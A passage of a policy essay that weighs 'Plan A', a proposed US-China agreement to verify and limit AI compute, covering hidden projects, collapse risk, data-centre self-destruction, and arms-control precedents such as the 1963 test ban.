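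Plan A's idea of safety differs from MIRI's. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is absolute, so a hidden cluster is as dangerous in 2034 as in 2029, or more so if algorithms have improved. Plan A focuses more on how far a hidden project is behind the monitored ones. This approach can tolerate a less accurate inventory, but it also commits both countries to building much more compute.

### No rule for settling disagreements

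*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay by hardlyworking1, objects that the plan is only half of a deal because it details how governments would see all uses of compute but gives no procedures for deciding what to allow. The plan's wording supports this objection. In a passage the essay quotes, *AI 2040* says only that the parties would discuss any research that one of them objected to, and might then prohibit it.

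The two governments might disagree about raising the limit on capabilities, for example if China wants to raise it and the United States thinks the safety evidence is too weak. The more cautious government would decide when the limit rises if both had to consent, while the more impatient one would decide if either could go ahead after a period of consultation. Each country would want to know which rule applied before it gave up its own programme.

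AI 2040 does settle some questions of this kind. In its scenario, the United States gets 35 per cent of compute and robots, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent. But a fixed division does not help governments decide whether a particular training run is too dangerous. Even if inspectors established exactly what a company had done, the governments might still disagree about whether it was a violation.

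Supporters can reply that negotiators would write these rules, and that a scenario only has to show that a deal could work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, takes roughly that view in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He doesn't endorse the plan as written and thinks it needs a lot more work, but considers it worth doing. The reply is fair when applied to drafting the rules but weaker when applied to bargaining, because the two governments would probably fight hardest over the right to decide.

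### A hidden project with better software

Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a country using a hidden 1.5 per cent of compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal therefore has to achieve its purpose within roughly that time.

A country might do better if it kept a more efficient training method secret. If the method needed a tenth of the usual compute, 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would do the work of 15 per cent. The country would need a method about 66 times as efficient to match everyone else combined, but it would not have to match them all, because many companies would share the legal compute and use much of it to serve customers.

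Plan A is meant to limit such advantages by making almost all AI research public, so that each country could see most of the other's methods. The governments would also discourage big algorithmic advances. But researchers on a hidden project could read the published research too, and they would not publish their own.

A covert project could advance faster with a stolen model. AI 2040 recommends against releasing the weights of the most advanced models, because a covert project that obtained a capable enough model could use it to build better ones. It forecasts that, without a deal, AI would go from surpassing top experts to superintelligence in two months. A small hidden cluster would probably take longer than the leading companies, but inspectors could still have much less than a decade to find it.

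One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement worries that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Under Plan A they would publish it, so no one would need to steal it. The commenter would rather restrict who may learn about advanced AI research, and post Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that if both governments knew of such a method, either could use it secretly, so the agreement would depend on each choosing not to.

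Other replies questioned how likely the discovery is. One reader estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having more compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post argued that breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leaders use have been rare, and saw no reason why Plan A would make them more common.

The historical record is only moderately reassuring, because a government that cannot train large models in secret has more to gain from small ones and could assign its best researchers to them. Those researchers could also get help from licensed models, since Plan A keeps the use of finished models private. The plan would have AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, but it would be hard to make that monitoring strict while keeping users' work private.

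### If the deal collapses

Friedman cites AI 2040's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. By then the two countries would have far more chips than when they signed it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a race at that point would be much faster and more dangerous than one that had never stopped. If the original race would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster race adds little risk, but if the original risk was 10 per cent, a faster race could add a lot.

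Plan A is designed so that neither side would keep its computers if the deal broke down. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. In a breakdown, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy the sites first. The United States would do the same with its sites in Mongolia. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". A summary added in September asks for self-destruct switches at the data centres.

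Friedman thinks the arrangement could have the opposite effect. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side's weapons can survive a first strike, whereas these data centres would be valuable and easy to attack. In a crisis, either government might seize or destroy them because of a false alarm. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host them. According to hardlyworking1, lead author Thomas Larsen accepts that more data centres are a good idea only if rapid progress has large benefits and both the verification and the destruction are reliable. If either were unreliable, having more chips would only make a failure more harmful.

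### Inspections that help an enemy

Harack and colleagues list the trade-off between transparency and security first among the difficulties of verifying an AI agreement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) give the general argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do so. Each needs to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other is complying, but it may also learn where those forces are and how to defeat them. If any access that would reassure one side is too risky for the other, they will not reach an agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

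Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, but it also had good reason to fear that some of what they learned could help an enemy attack it. In early 1999, American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The air strikes of December 1998 had hit suspected weapons sites and also units that protected Saddam Hussein.

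Information that helps inspectors verify what a data centre is doing can also help a rival. Inspectors can use the address to visit and count the chips, but an air force could use it to find them. Details of a training run show whether it was legal, but they might also show a competitor how to copy it.

*AI 2040* recognises how difficult this is. In one of its alternative futures, China insists on checking American compliance, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and the deal fails. Plan A avoids the problem largely by making almost all research public, which leaves inspectors few training methods to steal. It also deliberately makes the data centres planned for Canada and Mongolia vulnerable.

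This is consistent, but the difficulty comes earlier, because the United States would have to give up its lead in algorithms before it benefited from the deal. Friedman thinks Washington would find that unacceptable. If the terms preserved the American lead instead, he expects Beijing to see them as containment.

### Three inspections or seven

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how the trade-off can limit an agreement. By the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union said they wanted to ban every test. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. They had once asked for about 20 annual visits. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator had said a similar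 number would be enough. The negotiator denied saying so. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five of 100 suspicious tremors in a year were secret tests. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 14 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits would have a 31 per cent chance. The four extra visits would more than double the chance of detection, but it would still be low. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors.

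Both leaders had concerns beyond detection. Khrushchev regarded inspection as a cover for espionage, so even three visits were a concession. John F. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and some senators thought he had already conceded too much.

In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but left underground tests legal. After the treaty, both superpowers carried out more tests than before it, nearly all underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the development of new weapons.

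The United States and China could likewise begin with whatever they can check from outside, but that would cover less than the 1963 treaty did. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether it is training a model, so an agreement that relied on satellites alone could hardly restrict training.

### Keeping secrets out of the evidence

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks raises the secrecy objection about AI. It describes a hypothetical system in which developers would declare large training runs in advance and inspectors would check them under managed access.

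Advance declaration would help with the timing. If a company declares a run that will last 58 days, inspectors can take the full five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at an undeclared site and still arrive with more than 90 per cent of the run to go. They could confirm where the run was taking place and how many chips it used without a surprise visit. A company could avoid these inspections by not declaring its run, so inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared training.

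The proposed remedy for the secrecy problem is to separate information that shows compliance from information that somebody could exploit. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a sealed computing room that does this by releasing little more than whether a sample passed.

How well this works depends on the rule. A limit on FLOP is the easiest case, because the system can check a total without revealing what the model is for. A ban on training for particular purposes is harder, because a person or a system has to examine the data and judge it. Locations are harder still, because inspectors need to know where a building is to count its chips, and encryption cannot protect a 100-megawatt data centre from being bombed.

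An agreement that covered only civilian sites would not require either government to reveal its military computers, but it would give both an obvious place to hide forbidden training. The exception for military data centres in MIRI's draft creates a similar weakness.

### Smaller first steps

Friedman would begin cooperation with China through mutual notifications, managed access to declared civilian clusters, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and crisis hotlines. In return, China might get some conditional relief from export controls. Either side could reverse these concessions if the other cheated, whereas published research is harder to take back. Before the two governments depended on inspections, these steps would also show whether they could run one without a quarrel.

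The AI Futures Project has moved somewhat in the same direction. In August 2026, according to Hamamoto, it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and try to extend the rules abroad later. It argued that this would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have fewer advanced American models to learn from. In a July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, also favoured introducing American rules first and then inviting China to match them. Starting at home would let the United States test declarations and inspections, but China would have no reason to trust the results unless it could check them.

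Scientists from both countries have also made proposals. In March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and called on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Each government would keep its own register, so neither would have to open its data centres to the other. In Venice that September, the group called for research into ways to verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. The participants did not speak for their governments, but their statements show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on the first step of a declaration system.

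Chinese officials have also warned about competition. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang telling an audience at Davos in January 2025 that "disorderly competition" in AI could become a "gray rhino", a visible danger that people ignore. That warning doesn't mean China would accept American inspectors. Friedman argues that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and might fully understand the risks of AI yet still prefer a weaker system under its own control. Plan A expects China to be more willing, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

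Some critics reject the comparison with arms control. In Mowshowitz's collection of responses, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a deep divide between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who do not. If Lee is right, the problem is much smaller, and inspecting data centres like missile bases would be an expensive way to address it. Others accept the danger but think the United States would never make such a deal with an authoritarian rival.

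Another objection is that tracking so many chips would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the proposed rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which American manufacturers already have to follow without the country having become a police state. The comparison works for factories and large data centres, but it would fit less well if better algorithms forced governments to track the few chips that a small laboratory or a hobbyist might own.

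Official talks have dealt with narrower questions. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not say how either country would check this. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

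An incident channel can be useful without inspectors, because a government that has lost control of an AI system may want the other government to know quickly. It could also give officials some practice in exchanging technical information. But each government could choose which incidents to report, and the other would still have to rely on its own intelligence to learn about the rest.
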